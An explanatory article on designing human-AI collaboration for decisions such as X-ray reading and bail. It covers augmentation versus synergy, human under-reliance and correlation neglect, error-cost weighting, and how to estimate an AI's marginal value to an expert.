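# Designing human-AI collaboration: when AI assistance is enough for good decisions

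## How people and AI systems share a decision

Human-AI collaboration on a decision means that a person and an AI system both contribute to one judgment, such as whether a patient has a disease, whether a defendant should get bail, or whether a public statement is true. Whoever designs the collaboration, perhaps a hospital or a social media platform, decides which cases the AI handles alone, which go to a person, and what that person sees. The obvious design, and the usual one in medicine, is to show the person the AI's output every time and let the person decide, but this often works less well than it should.

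### One X-ray and two readers

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model. The model, which was trained on about 250,000 labeled X-rays, gives a probability for each of several chest conditions. That probability is the AI's *assessment*. Assessments are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the X-rays rated 70% for a condition show it. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy, because a model that gave every patient the average rate of a disease would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help radiologists tell which patients have it.

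The radiologist looks at the same image as the model, and normally also has the referring doctor's reason for ordering it, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. The model in the experiment had none of this clinical information, because privacy law and logistics make clinical histories hard to obtain for training. Whatever a person knows about a case apart from the AI's output is *private information*. This includes the radiologist's own reading of the image, although much of it will duplicate what the model extracted.

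Under *automation*, the hospital decides the case using the AI's assessment alone, with no person involved, which might suit a film rated at 1%. Under *delegation*, the hospital sends the film to a radiologist and chooses its *disclosure*, meaning what it tells the radiologist about the assessment: the full 70%, something coarser such as "uncertain", or nothing. A radiologist who is told nothing but knows that the hospital automates the clear-cut films can still infer that this one was not clear-cut.

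*Augmentation* means that a person does better with AI than alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyzed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Radiologists reading knee MRI scans were right 76% of the time unaided and 77% with the AI, which scored 80% on its own. This is augmentation without synergy, and on accuracy alone, always following the AI would have been better. Orthopedists looking for spinal fractures went from 79% to 88% with an AI that scored 78% on its own, which is synergy.

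The knee study also shows how such a pair goes wrong. In 284 readings the AI was right where the radiologist's first answer was wrong, and in 238 of those the radiologist stuck with the wrong answer. This is *under-reliance*, rejecting the AI when it is right. *Over-reliance*, following the AI when it is wrong, was much rarer: in 223 readings the radiologist started out right against a wrong AI, and gave way in 21. (The AI in that study was simulated, so the counts are evidence about the doctors and not about any product.)

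### Why extra information should not hurt, and does

A perfectly rational radiologist would, on average, do at least as well with the AI's assessment as without it, because she could always ignore it. She would also do at least as well as the AI alone, because she could always adopt its answer. "Rational" here means that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability (she is a Bayesian) and has correct beliefs about how reliable each source is and how much the sources overlap.

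In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) used a definition from earlier work, under which one source of evidence is more informative than another if, whatever the decision and however serious each error is, a person can achieve every result with the first that they could achieve with the second. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the second source by adding random noise to the first, as one can make a blurred X-ray from a sharp one but not the reverse. He also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that it holds for questions with more than two. An X-ray plus an assessment is at least as informative as the X-ray alone, since discarding the assessment leaves the X-ray.

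Real radiologists did not behave like this. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet its assessments did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas the clinical history did. The participants did better when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, an error called *correlation neglect*. In the paper's theoretical model, the harm comes from correlation neglect. Giving a good signal too little weight can do no harm on its own, because the person still adjusts in the right direction.

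Numbers from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrate correlation neglect. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment. If both flags instead come from the same shadow on the same film, so that the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the second flag for independent confirmation will act as if the probability were 83.1%.

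*Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes between using too little AI advice and being unable to tell right advice from wrong. Urging people to trust the AI more can only address the first problem, and it backfires when the person is more accurate than the AI. People also seem to misjudge when this is the case. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

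AI advice can worsen even a rational radiologist's decisions when gathering evidence takes effort. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision-maker who sees the AI's advice first and then chooses how much more evidence to gather. In its example, a patient may be in a severe state, where treatment helps a great deal, a low-risk state, where it helps a little, or a state where it does harm. Without AI, the doctor investigates before acting. An AI hint can make her sure enough to stop investigating, and the evidence she misses can be worth more to the patient than the hint was. This is *effort crowd-out*, in which a person works less on a case because an AI opinion is available. The doctor may still be better off overall because she saves effort, but the decision is worse. Blackwell's guarantee still holds in one important class of problems, those with only two possible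 states. Chen and colleagues prove that in these problems, under their assumptions about the effort of gathering evidence, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision.

The central puzzle is that an accurate and informative AI can leave an expert no better off. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," said Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). He and the cardiologist Eric Topol had just published an editorial arguing that AI systems and radiologists should have clearly separate roles.

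### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The question of when AI assistance is enough runs into a word that researchers use in several ways.

In the first sense, a statistic is sufficient for the *designer*. In statistics, Ronald Fisher in 1922 called a summary sufficient if the raw data could add nothing further about the quantity of interest. In economics, *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (Chetty, 2008) showed that a small set of measured quantities can answer many policy questions without a full model of how people behave. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) applies the idea to AI assistance. Its statistic is the accuracy curve V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after learning that the AI's calibrated assessment is x. A designer who has the curve and knows how often each assessment occurs can work out the most accurate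 design without knowing why people respond as they do, if people's accuracy depends on the AI's message only through x, which is a substantive assumption. The economist Kleven argues that workable versions of the sufficient-statistics approach do rest on a model of behavior.

A second sense of "enough" is whether the person has enough information to decide well, which depends on what she can do with it. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies an algorithm that picks which facts a person should use for a prediction. Acting alone, the algorithm would use every available fact, but when it selects facts for a person, it has to weigh how informative they are against how badly she is likely to misread them. Less detailed information can also be nearly as useful. In the fact-checking experiment that tested the accuracy curve, a three-level "stoplight" signal helped people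 about as much as the exact probability.

In the phrase "sufficient-statistic approach", "sufficient" means that the curve gives the designer enough information to choose a design. Readers can easily take it to mean that the AI's information is enough for people to decide well, which it may not be. In the same experiment, people who saw a confident AI assessment were right less often than the AI would have been alone. The curve captured this shortfall, so the designer could still use it to find the best design, which left those cases to the AI.

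The third sense is the logical one, meaning conditions that guarantee *synergy*. Campagner and colleagues start with the case where any answer the person and the AI share becomes the final decision, so only disagreements matter. The pair then beats the AI alone exactly when the person correctly overrides it more often than she wrongly rejects it. It beats the person alone exactly when she adopts right answers from the AI more often than wrong ones. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy. The knee radiologists met the second condition, adopting 46 right answers and 21 wrong ones, but failed the first, with 202 correct overrides and 238 wrong rejections. In a dozen readings, the final decision differed from a shared answer, but these were too few to change either result. The conditions provide a target and a way to locate a failure, but not a method for producing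 correct overrides.

### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing expert judgment with formulas long before machine learning was common. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' forecasts with forecasts calculated from a formula. He found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, according to extracts reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, relapse into crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early for a sweeping generalization. In his 1996 preface he cited 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favored the clinician.

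In one study, a clerk at the University of Minnesota forecast the grades of 162 first-year students using a crude equation with two inputs, school rank and an aptitude score. Experienced counselors had the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form filled out by the student, and an interview. The counselors' forecasts correlated with actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. The difference was not significant, and the counselors' additional information did not measurably improve their forecasts.

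Another of Meehl's studies was in effect an early test of algorithmic advice. Fourteen counselors forecast the grades of 543 students. Those who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. But weak forecasters who could use the formula's table caught up with the good ones. In current terms, the weaker counselors showed augmentation but there was no synergy.

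Meehl still saw a use for human judgment, as his best-known example shows. Suppose a formula gives high odds that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an acquaintance knows that he has just broken his leg. She should overrule the formula because she knows a decisive fact that it doesn't include. Similarly, a radiologist who has read the patient's history sometimes knows a decisive fact that the AI system doesn't take into account.

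But people see broken-leg cases where there are none. Every override feels justified to the person making it, and the counselors who departed from the formula presumably had their reasons. Campagner and colleagues require that genuine broken-leg cases exist and that the person recognize them more often than she invents them. In four of their seven clinical studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors did not meet the second condition.

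### The designer's choices

The hospital with the X-ray model first has to set the baseline that the joint decision must beat and decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. Next, it needs to estimate what the model's assessment adds to what its radiologists already see, since a very accurate model may mostly repeat them. Then it can decide which films to automate, which to delegate, whether to split the reading into subtasks, and who has the final say. Finally, it chooses the display for the films that reach a radiologist.

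How cases are divided between the AI and radiologists and how the AI's assessment is displayed affect each other, because a radiologist who never sees the easy films will read the remaining ones differently. The hospital can choose both together, using data on how accurately its own radiologists decide at each level of the AI's assessment. It should then test the resulting design alongside simpler alternatives on new cases, and compare the outcome with results from experiments and clinical trials elsewhere. Once the system is running, someone has to keep checking that the radiologists still catch the AI's errors, since both the model and their habits will change.

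## Setting the standard a joint decision must meet

Before the hospital can say whether its X-ray workflow works, it has to decide whether the workflow must beat the radiologist alone, the model alone, or the better of the two. The same result can meet one of these standards and fail another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time by itself. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but together they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

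### Person alone, AI alone, or the better of the two

When a person has to make the decision, the right baseline is that person working alone. Law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. In a bail hearing, for example, a judge has to make the ruling, so how well the AI would do by itself doesn't matter. The court needs to know whether judges decide better with the AI than without it, an improvement called augmentation.

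When a system already runs without people and someone proposes adding a reviewer, the natural baseline is the AI alone, and the reviewer has to correct more errors than she introduces. When the hospital can use either the radiologist or the model alone, the pair should outperform the better of the two, which is called synergy. Otherwise the hospital could do at least as well by using the better one alone.

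The easiest standard to meet is doing better than unaided people. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A hospital that compares its workflow only with unaided radiologists will therefore probably find that the workflow does better. If nothing prevents automation, the hospital may miss that the AI alone would do even better.

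The hotel-review experiment also had people classify birds, using the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. People were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. But part of the difference between the two tasks may just be arithmetic, as the clinical counts below show.

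### What each kind of error costs

Accuracy counts a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad, which few hospitals would accept. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give a false negative (a miss) a weight of 1 and a false positive (a false alarm) a weight of ℓ. They score a way of deciding by its share of misses plus ℓ times its share of false alarms, so a lower score is better.

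Suppose that in 1,000 X-rays the radiologists alone miss 40 fractures and raise 50 false alarms, and that with the AI they miss 20 and raise 100. On plain accuracy they do better alone, with 90 errors against 120. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, ℓ is 0.1, and they do better with the AI, with a weighted total of 30 against 45. The two options are equally good at ℓ = 0.4, where a miss is two and a half times as bad. So the hospital only needs to judge whether a miss is more or less than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm, not exactly how much worse it is. With real data the point where the options are equal is uncertain, and Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to find the values of ℓ at which the evidence favors each option and the range in between where it is inconclusive.

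An option that produces both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than another is better no matter how serious each type of error is. Campagner and colleagues trace a condition of this kind to Meehl, under which the algorithm must beat the clinician both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested their method on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges were randomly assigned to see or not see an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm was harsher than the judges. In hearings where the judge did not see its recommendation, it favored cash bail in 195 cases where the judge did not, while the judge favored cash bail in 89 cases where the algorithm did not. Showing judges the recommendation did not change their error rate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judges. In particular, it produced more false positives, meaning it recommended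 cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. A court that considered unnecessary bail a minor harm would give these errors less weight.

Such decisions are hard to score because nobody observes what a defendant on cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment solves this problem when comparing judges with and without the recommendation, because both groups of hearings contain, on average, the same share of defendants who would have behaved well. If judges with the recommendation release three more of these defendants in every hundred hearings, they must be wrongly demanding bail from three fewer. The algorithm alone never decided a hearing, so the data give only upper and lower limits on how it compares with the judges.

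### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Once the baseline is set, the hospital needs to know why its human-AI pair passed or failed. Campagner and colleagues give each decision a three-digit code, which records whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The table gives their counts for each code in two clinical studies.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
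|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrongly rejects a correct AI | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person adopts the AI's correct answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person gives way to a wrong AI | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rightly overrides a wrong AI | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
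| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Three conditions follow from these patterns. *Human Correction* holds if right overrides (101) outnumber wrong rejections (010). *Algorithmic Correction* holds if the person adopts correct answers from the AI (011) more often than she accepts wrong ones (100). *Agreement* holds if any answer the person and the AI share becomes the final decision, so that 001 and 110 never occur. The first two are the conditions for synergy from the previous section, and the paper states that result as Theorem 1.

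Counting cases shows why it holds. The pair is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Two patterns appear in both lists and cancel. Writing n(101) for the number of cases with pattern 101, and so on, this leaves

pair's right answers − AI's right answers = [n(101) − n(010)] + [n(001) − n(110)]

and, by the same steps for the person's first answers,

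pair's right answers − person's right answers = [n(011) − n(100)] + [n(001) − n(110)].

Under Agreement, the last bracket in each line is zero, so the pair beats the AI exactly when Human Correction holds and beats the person exactly when Algorithmic Correction holds. Theorem 4 does not assume Agreement, so the last bracket remains, and there is synergy exactly when both sums are positive. A pair can therefore achieve synergy even if it gets some cases wrong that the person and the AI would each get right alone, as long as it corrects enough errors elsewhere.

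The theorems are true by arithmetic for any set of decisions with known answers, so no experiment could refute them. They are useful for finding the cases where a pair lost its advantage, but they can't be used to predict whether a new workflow will produce more right overrides than wrong rejections.

### Two clinical studies worked through

In the knee study, radiologists correctly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly rejected its answer 238 times, a net loss of 36 right answers compared with the AI alone. They also abandoned a right answer they shared with the AI 11 times and a shared wrong one once, a net loss of 10 more. Together, the radiologists and AI therefore got 46 fewer readings right than the AI alone (1,196 against 1,242, or 77% against 80%). They still got 15 more right than the radiologists alone, because radiologists switched to a right AI answer 46 times and to a wrong one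 21 times, and lost the same 10 shared answers.

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from video clips with the help of a real AI tool. The pair scored 80%, compared with 77% for the doctors' first answers and 73% for the AI. Right overrides outnumbered wrong rejections by 703 (954 − 251), and changes to shared answers added a net 72, so the pair had 775 more right answers than the AI. It had 359 more than the doctors' first answers (827 − 540 + 72). Agreement fails because in 418 readings the final decision differed from an answer the doctor and the AI had both given, so Theorem 4 applies. Both of its sums are well above zero.

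The counts also show how well each group could tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. When the endoscopists disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 64% of the time if it was right and 23% of the time if it was wrong. The radiologists hardly distinguished between the two situations, keeping their own answer 91% of the time if it was right and 84% of the time if it was wrong.

This matters more when the AI is the stronger partner. In the knee study, the AI was right in 284 of the 507 disagreements and the radiologist in 223. A radiologist who stuck to her answer equally often whether she was right or wrong would make more wrong rejections than right overrides, no matter how often she stuck to it. To satisfy Human Correction, the group would have had to keep wrong answers less than 71% of the time while still defending right ones as often as they did. The reverse is true when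 the person is the stronger partner, which may explain some of the difference between the results for hotel reviews and birds.

Three of the seven studies showed synergy: the colorectal study, one on spinal X-rays and one on the severity of ulcerative colitis. In the other four, the AI was the stronger partner, and Campagner and colleagues blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee counts don't fit that explanation well, because the radiologists overrode the AI in 440 of 507 disagreements. The arithmetic above is enough to explain the failure in that study.

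In the colitis study, doctors rejected the AI's correct answer 345 times and adopted it only 174 times, which is heavy under-reliance. The collaboration still achieved synergy because the doctors also overrode the AI's wrong answers 494 times. A hospital that judged this workflow only by how often doctors accepted correct advice would have considered it a failure.

Campagner and colleagues present the seven studies as illustrations, not as a controlled test of the theory. Several used a simulated AI. Since the doctors answered twice, some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. For example, the endoscopists corrected 245 wrong answers that the AI had also given, and those corrections are hard to attribute to the AI's answers.

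### How well the pair could have done

Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is a low standard if the pair could have done much better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the pair's performance with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The ceiling, called the *rational benchmark*, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right on such a case, and picks the one with the higher expected score. The difference between the floor and the ceiling is the most that choosing between the two answers could add.

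The gap between the AI's score alone and the best possible joint score can be small. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI alone scored 68.9% on 1,886 questions. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between the two answers would have scored about 78%. The first method the researchers tried used confidence to choose between the answers and scored 69.3%.

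A real person can fall short of the ceiling by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, which causes *reliance loss*, or by following it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases, which causes *discrimination loss*. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person. The ceiling minus this score is the reliance loss, and this score minus the real person's score is the discrimination loss. They express both as fractions of the distance from floor to ceiling.

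The knee counts allow a rough version of the calculation. With hindsight, an ideal reader would get all 507 disagreements right. The radiologists got 248 right, so they lost 259. They followed the AI in 67 cases. An ideal reader limited to 67 switches would make them all where the AI was right and keep her own 223 right answers, for a total of 290. The radiologists therefore lost 217 cases by following the AI too rarely and 42 by following it in the wrong places. The endoscopists lost more cases by following the AI in the wrong places (502) than by following it too often (289). Hindsight sets the ceiling too high, because no real reader could tell in every case whether the AI was right. Guo and colleagues used a similarly generous ceiling for their main results and checked their conclusions against a stricter one.

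Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs achieved synergy, but explanations of the AI's answers did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making participants more skeptical across the board would have improved their performance by almost nothing.

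The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, also used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the ceiling was barely above the floor, which made the task a poor place to look for synergy, whichever display was used. The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The original analysis had found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

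Guo and colleagues reserve "over-reliance" for following the AI too often overall. They reject the more common usage, which counts every acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance, because it can lead to contradictions. A team that scores below the AI alone would have done better to follow it more, yet researchers who count accepted wrong answers often conclude that such teams rely on the AI too much. The common usage also treats a close call the same as an obvious mistake. If an AI is right nine times in ten, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The common usage is still useful for describing single cases, as with the radiologists above, as long as readers don't assume that every accepted wrong answer reflects bad judgment.

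### What participants need to know

A researcher who claims that someone judged badly has to show that the person could have judged better with the information they had. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments on AI-assisted decisions don't meet this standard. They reviewed 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021, 39 of which involved decisions with a checkable answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

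An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), describes an imaginary experiment. Participants decide whether to book flights, and lose money each time they book one that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. They see the flight's details, an AI's prediction and a figure labeled "the model's confidence". They know the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. The researchers find that people who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

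A rational participant could not have solved this problem. To work out the chance of a delay, she needs either the general rate of delays and how it relates to the model's predictions, or a confidence figure that already takes everything into account. She can't tell from the label whether the figure is the chance that this prediction is right or the model's usual success rate on similar flights. Participants will guess differently, and the researchers then score them all against an answer that none of them could have derived. The researchers could easily fix this by defining the figure as the probability that the prediction is right, given both the flight's details and what the model predicted. Participants would then no longer need to know the general rate of delays.

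Another weakness is that only 7 of the 39 studies scored participants by the rule that determined their pay, and at least 14 paid a flat fee. Someone who loses more for missing a delay than for refusing a flight needlessly should refuse more flights. That person will look biased to a researcher who counts only right and wrong answers.

When participants do have what they need, they can still fall short in four ways. A person may start with wrong beliefs about how common delays are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or make a bad choice given that conclusion. These problems have different remedies, and no one can tell from an underspecified experiment which remedy is needed.

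The critique undermines inferring a bias from a pattern of decisions. Campagner and colleagues list a bias next to most of their eight patterns, such as "automation bias" for giving way to a wrong AI, but a radiologist who gives way may have had good reason to think that the AI was more reliable on that kind of film. An experiment can still show that an AI helped if it randomly gives the AI to some people and they are right more often. The synergy counts also remain valid, since they only compare outcomes.

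One might object that real doctors never receive a full specification either, and that coping without one is part of their job. Hullman and colleagues answer that researchers can include what participants already know by first recording the participants' own predictions, as Guo and colleagues do. For a hospital, the objection still has some force, because a shortfall caused by a badly labeled confidence figure harms patients as much as one caused by poor reasoning. But if the label is the cause, the hospital should fix it rather than train its radiologists about bias.

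### Whether synergy is worth pursuing

So far we have assumed that synergy is worth having. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make four objections to using it as the gold standard. First, synergy has little theory behind it. Second, researchers can calculate it only afterwards, from cases with known answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her. Third, it measures only accuracy, and only relative to the human and the AI alone, so two very inaccurate predictors can achieve synergy by being slightly more accurate together. Fourth, it is either achieved or not, regardless of how large the gain is or the resources needed to achieve it.

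The complaint about hindsight is weaker than it seems, because it applies equally to the AI's own accuracy and a hospital choosing a workflow has to rely on past cases anyway. It becomes serious when the model or the readers change, because the old counts then came from a different pair. A hospital can address the problem of relative accuracy by also requiring a minimum absolute score and by checking groups of patients separately, since an overall gain can hide a loss for some groups.

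The strongest objection to requiring synergy is the time and work it takes. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory where a certified examiner and a speaker-recognition tool compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Each is reliable, they usually agree, and working together improves the results only slightly. But every extra round of comparison takes up the examiner's scarce time and needs documentation that will hold up under cross-examination, while other cases wait. The laboratory is right to accept synergy when it takes little extra work, but not to make it a goal.

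Ferrario and colleagues base their solution on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in accepting the output of a computation if the process behind it is reliable. Here, that process is the person and the AI working together under a fixed procedure. A record of synergy is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable. Other evidence includes how well the process fits the field's scientific standards and the quality of training, monitoring and audits. But a process can be reliable without synergy. If an AI never made a mistake, no human-AI pair could outperform it, yet a doctor who always deferred to it would still be part of a reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement.

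This explains why a patient or a court might reasonably accept a pair's decision, but it gives a designer little help when the evidence conflicts, because it provides no rule for weighing a good audit against a missing accuracy gain. The paper's cost formula is more practical. The pair is worth having if Δ − λc is positive, where Δ is the pair's gain over the better of the human and the AI alone, and c is the cost of working together. The exchange rate λ is the smallest improvement that the institution will accept for each unit of cost.

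In the colorectal study, doctors working with the AI made about 34 fewer errors per 1,000 readings than doctors alone, who were more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose that consulting the AI adds one minute to each reading. Avoiding one error then takes about half an hour of an endoscopist's time, so a hospital should adopt the workflow only if it is willing to spend at least that long to avoid an error. Ferrario and colleagues expect institutions such as hospitals to set a high λ because their staff's time is expensive. But errors in a hospital are expensive too, which is a reason to set a lower λ, so it isn't obvious what value a hospital should choose.

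The formula also needs adjusting to the choice of baseline. Where the law requires a person to decide, the gain should be measured against the person alone. The formula also leaves out designs that only save time or money, because it covers only cases where the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. If the X-ray model could clear half of the hospital's films with no loss of accuracy, there would be no gain to enter as Δ, but the hospital would free up a good deal of its radiologists' time.

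## Estimating what the AI adds to what the person knows

If a radiologist is going to read every film, a hospital choosing between two X-ray models should compare how much each would add to what she already knows, instead of picking the more accurate one as it normally would.

### The value of a signal

Amin and colleagues measure a signal by how much it can improve decisions. They start with someone who knows only the general rate of disease and takes whichever single action is best for every patient. The value of a signal S, written v(S), is the largest cut in that person's expected loss that anyone could achieve by using S as well as possible. It is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore a signal. If H is what the radiologist knows and A is the AI's assessment, the AI's marginal value is

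v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H),

which is the value of both together minus the value of what she had already.

An AI's marginal value can be very different from its value on its own. In the earlier example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, so 1,000 people in a million are sick. Suppose that treating a healthy person is as bad as missing a sick one, so a doctor should treat only when disease is more likely than not. The doctor and the AI each flag 700 of the sick people, along with 9,990 healthy ones. Most people flagged by either one are healthy, so neither flag alone justifies treatment, and each has a value of zero by itself. If the two flags rest on separate evidence, 490 sick people and about 100 healthy ones will get both, and treating this group prevents about 390 more errors than it causes. Because the doctor's flag has no value alone, that whole gain is the AI's marginal value.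 If the AI instead flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, its marginal value is zero.

A more accurate AI can also add less than a weaker one. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the combined accuracy of a person and an AI who share part of their evidence on a yes-or-no question, when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose a radiologist is right 76.0% of the time. One model is equally accurate, but she already has nine-tenths of the evidence it uses. If she combined its evidence with her own perfectly, she would reach only 76.6%. A second model is right 64% of the time, but all its evidence is new to her, so combining it perfectly with her own would bring her to 78.5%.

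The marginal value also depends on the reader. Amin and colleagues prove that it shrinks as a person's expertise grows, provided she uses the AI perfectly. A model that helps a trainee a great deal may help a senior radiologist very little, so an estimate from one group of readers will not apply to another.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The error that matters most when people combine evidence here is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 1. A positive test multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The doctor then reads the AI's advice, which also points to disease but rests on the same test. She should stay at 80%. If she treats the advice as a second test, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. The hospital's threshold for treatment is 90%,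 so she would treat a patient whose probability of disease is only 80%.

A 90% threshold makes sense if treating a healthy patient is nine times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated. Of 100 patients like this one, 80 are sick and 20 are healthy. Treating none of them does 80 units of harm, and treating all of them does 180 (20 × 9). The doctor therefore more than doubled the harm by counting the AI's advice as new evidence, even though the advice was sound.

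With a threshold of 50%, the same mistake would not have changed the decision, since 80% and 94% are both above it. Double counting mostly makes people too confident in a conclusion they had already reached, but it can reverse the conclusion when they also have evidence against it. If the doctor's examination had divided the odds by 8, the correct odds would be 4 to 8, a probability of 33%. Counting the test twice would make them 16 to 8, or 67%.

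### When a weak AI does harm

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI help into two parts:

benefit of AI help = v(A|H) − behavioral penalty.

The penalty is what the person loses by using the AI's information imperfectly. If the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between her estimate and the one an ideal reasoner would reach from the same information. AI help does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. The formula compares the person and AI together with a person who uses her own information perfectly, so a radiologist who sometimes misreads her own evidence could gain more from an AI than the formula implies.

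To work out when the penalty is the larger effect, the researchers picture each case as a large pool of equally informative clues. The person and the AI each get some of the clues and average them. *Information overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They argue that this share stays roughly constant in a given field as AI improves. If each new model draws more clues at random from the same pool, it adds shared and new clues in the same proportions as before. A new kind of input, such as the clinical histories that the X-ray model lacked, would change the pool and therefore the overlap.

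In their model, a person who ignores the overlap but is otherwise rational benefits from any AI, however weak, as long as the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because it gives her too few new clues to make up for those she counts twice, but a stronger AI can still help. The table applies their formulas to a case where background knowledge is worth as much as the person's own evidence. An AI of strength 1 has evidence as informative as hers.

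| Information overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best (synergy) | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | strength below 1.71 | strength above 1.71 |
| 60% | strength below 0.40 | strength 0.40 to 1.21 | strength above 1.21 |
| 85% | strength below 1 | never | strength above 1 |

In the first column of results, the AI impairs the person's decisions, and the hospital should withhold it. In the last column, automation would be the most accurate option. Augmentation covers the whole synergy range and can extend beyond it, since a person with a very strong AI may do better than she did alone but still worse than the AI. A perfectly rational person using the AI would never do worse than she would alone or than the AI would alone, so in this model the impairment and automation regions exist only because of correlation neglect.

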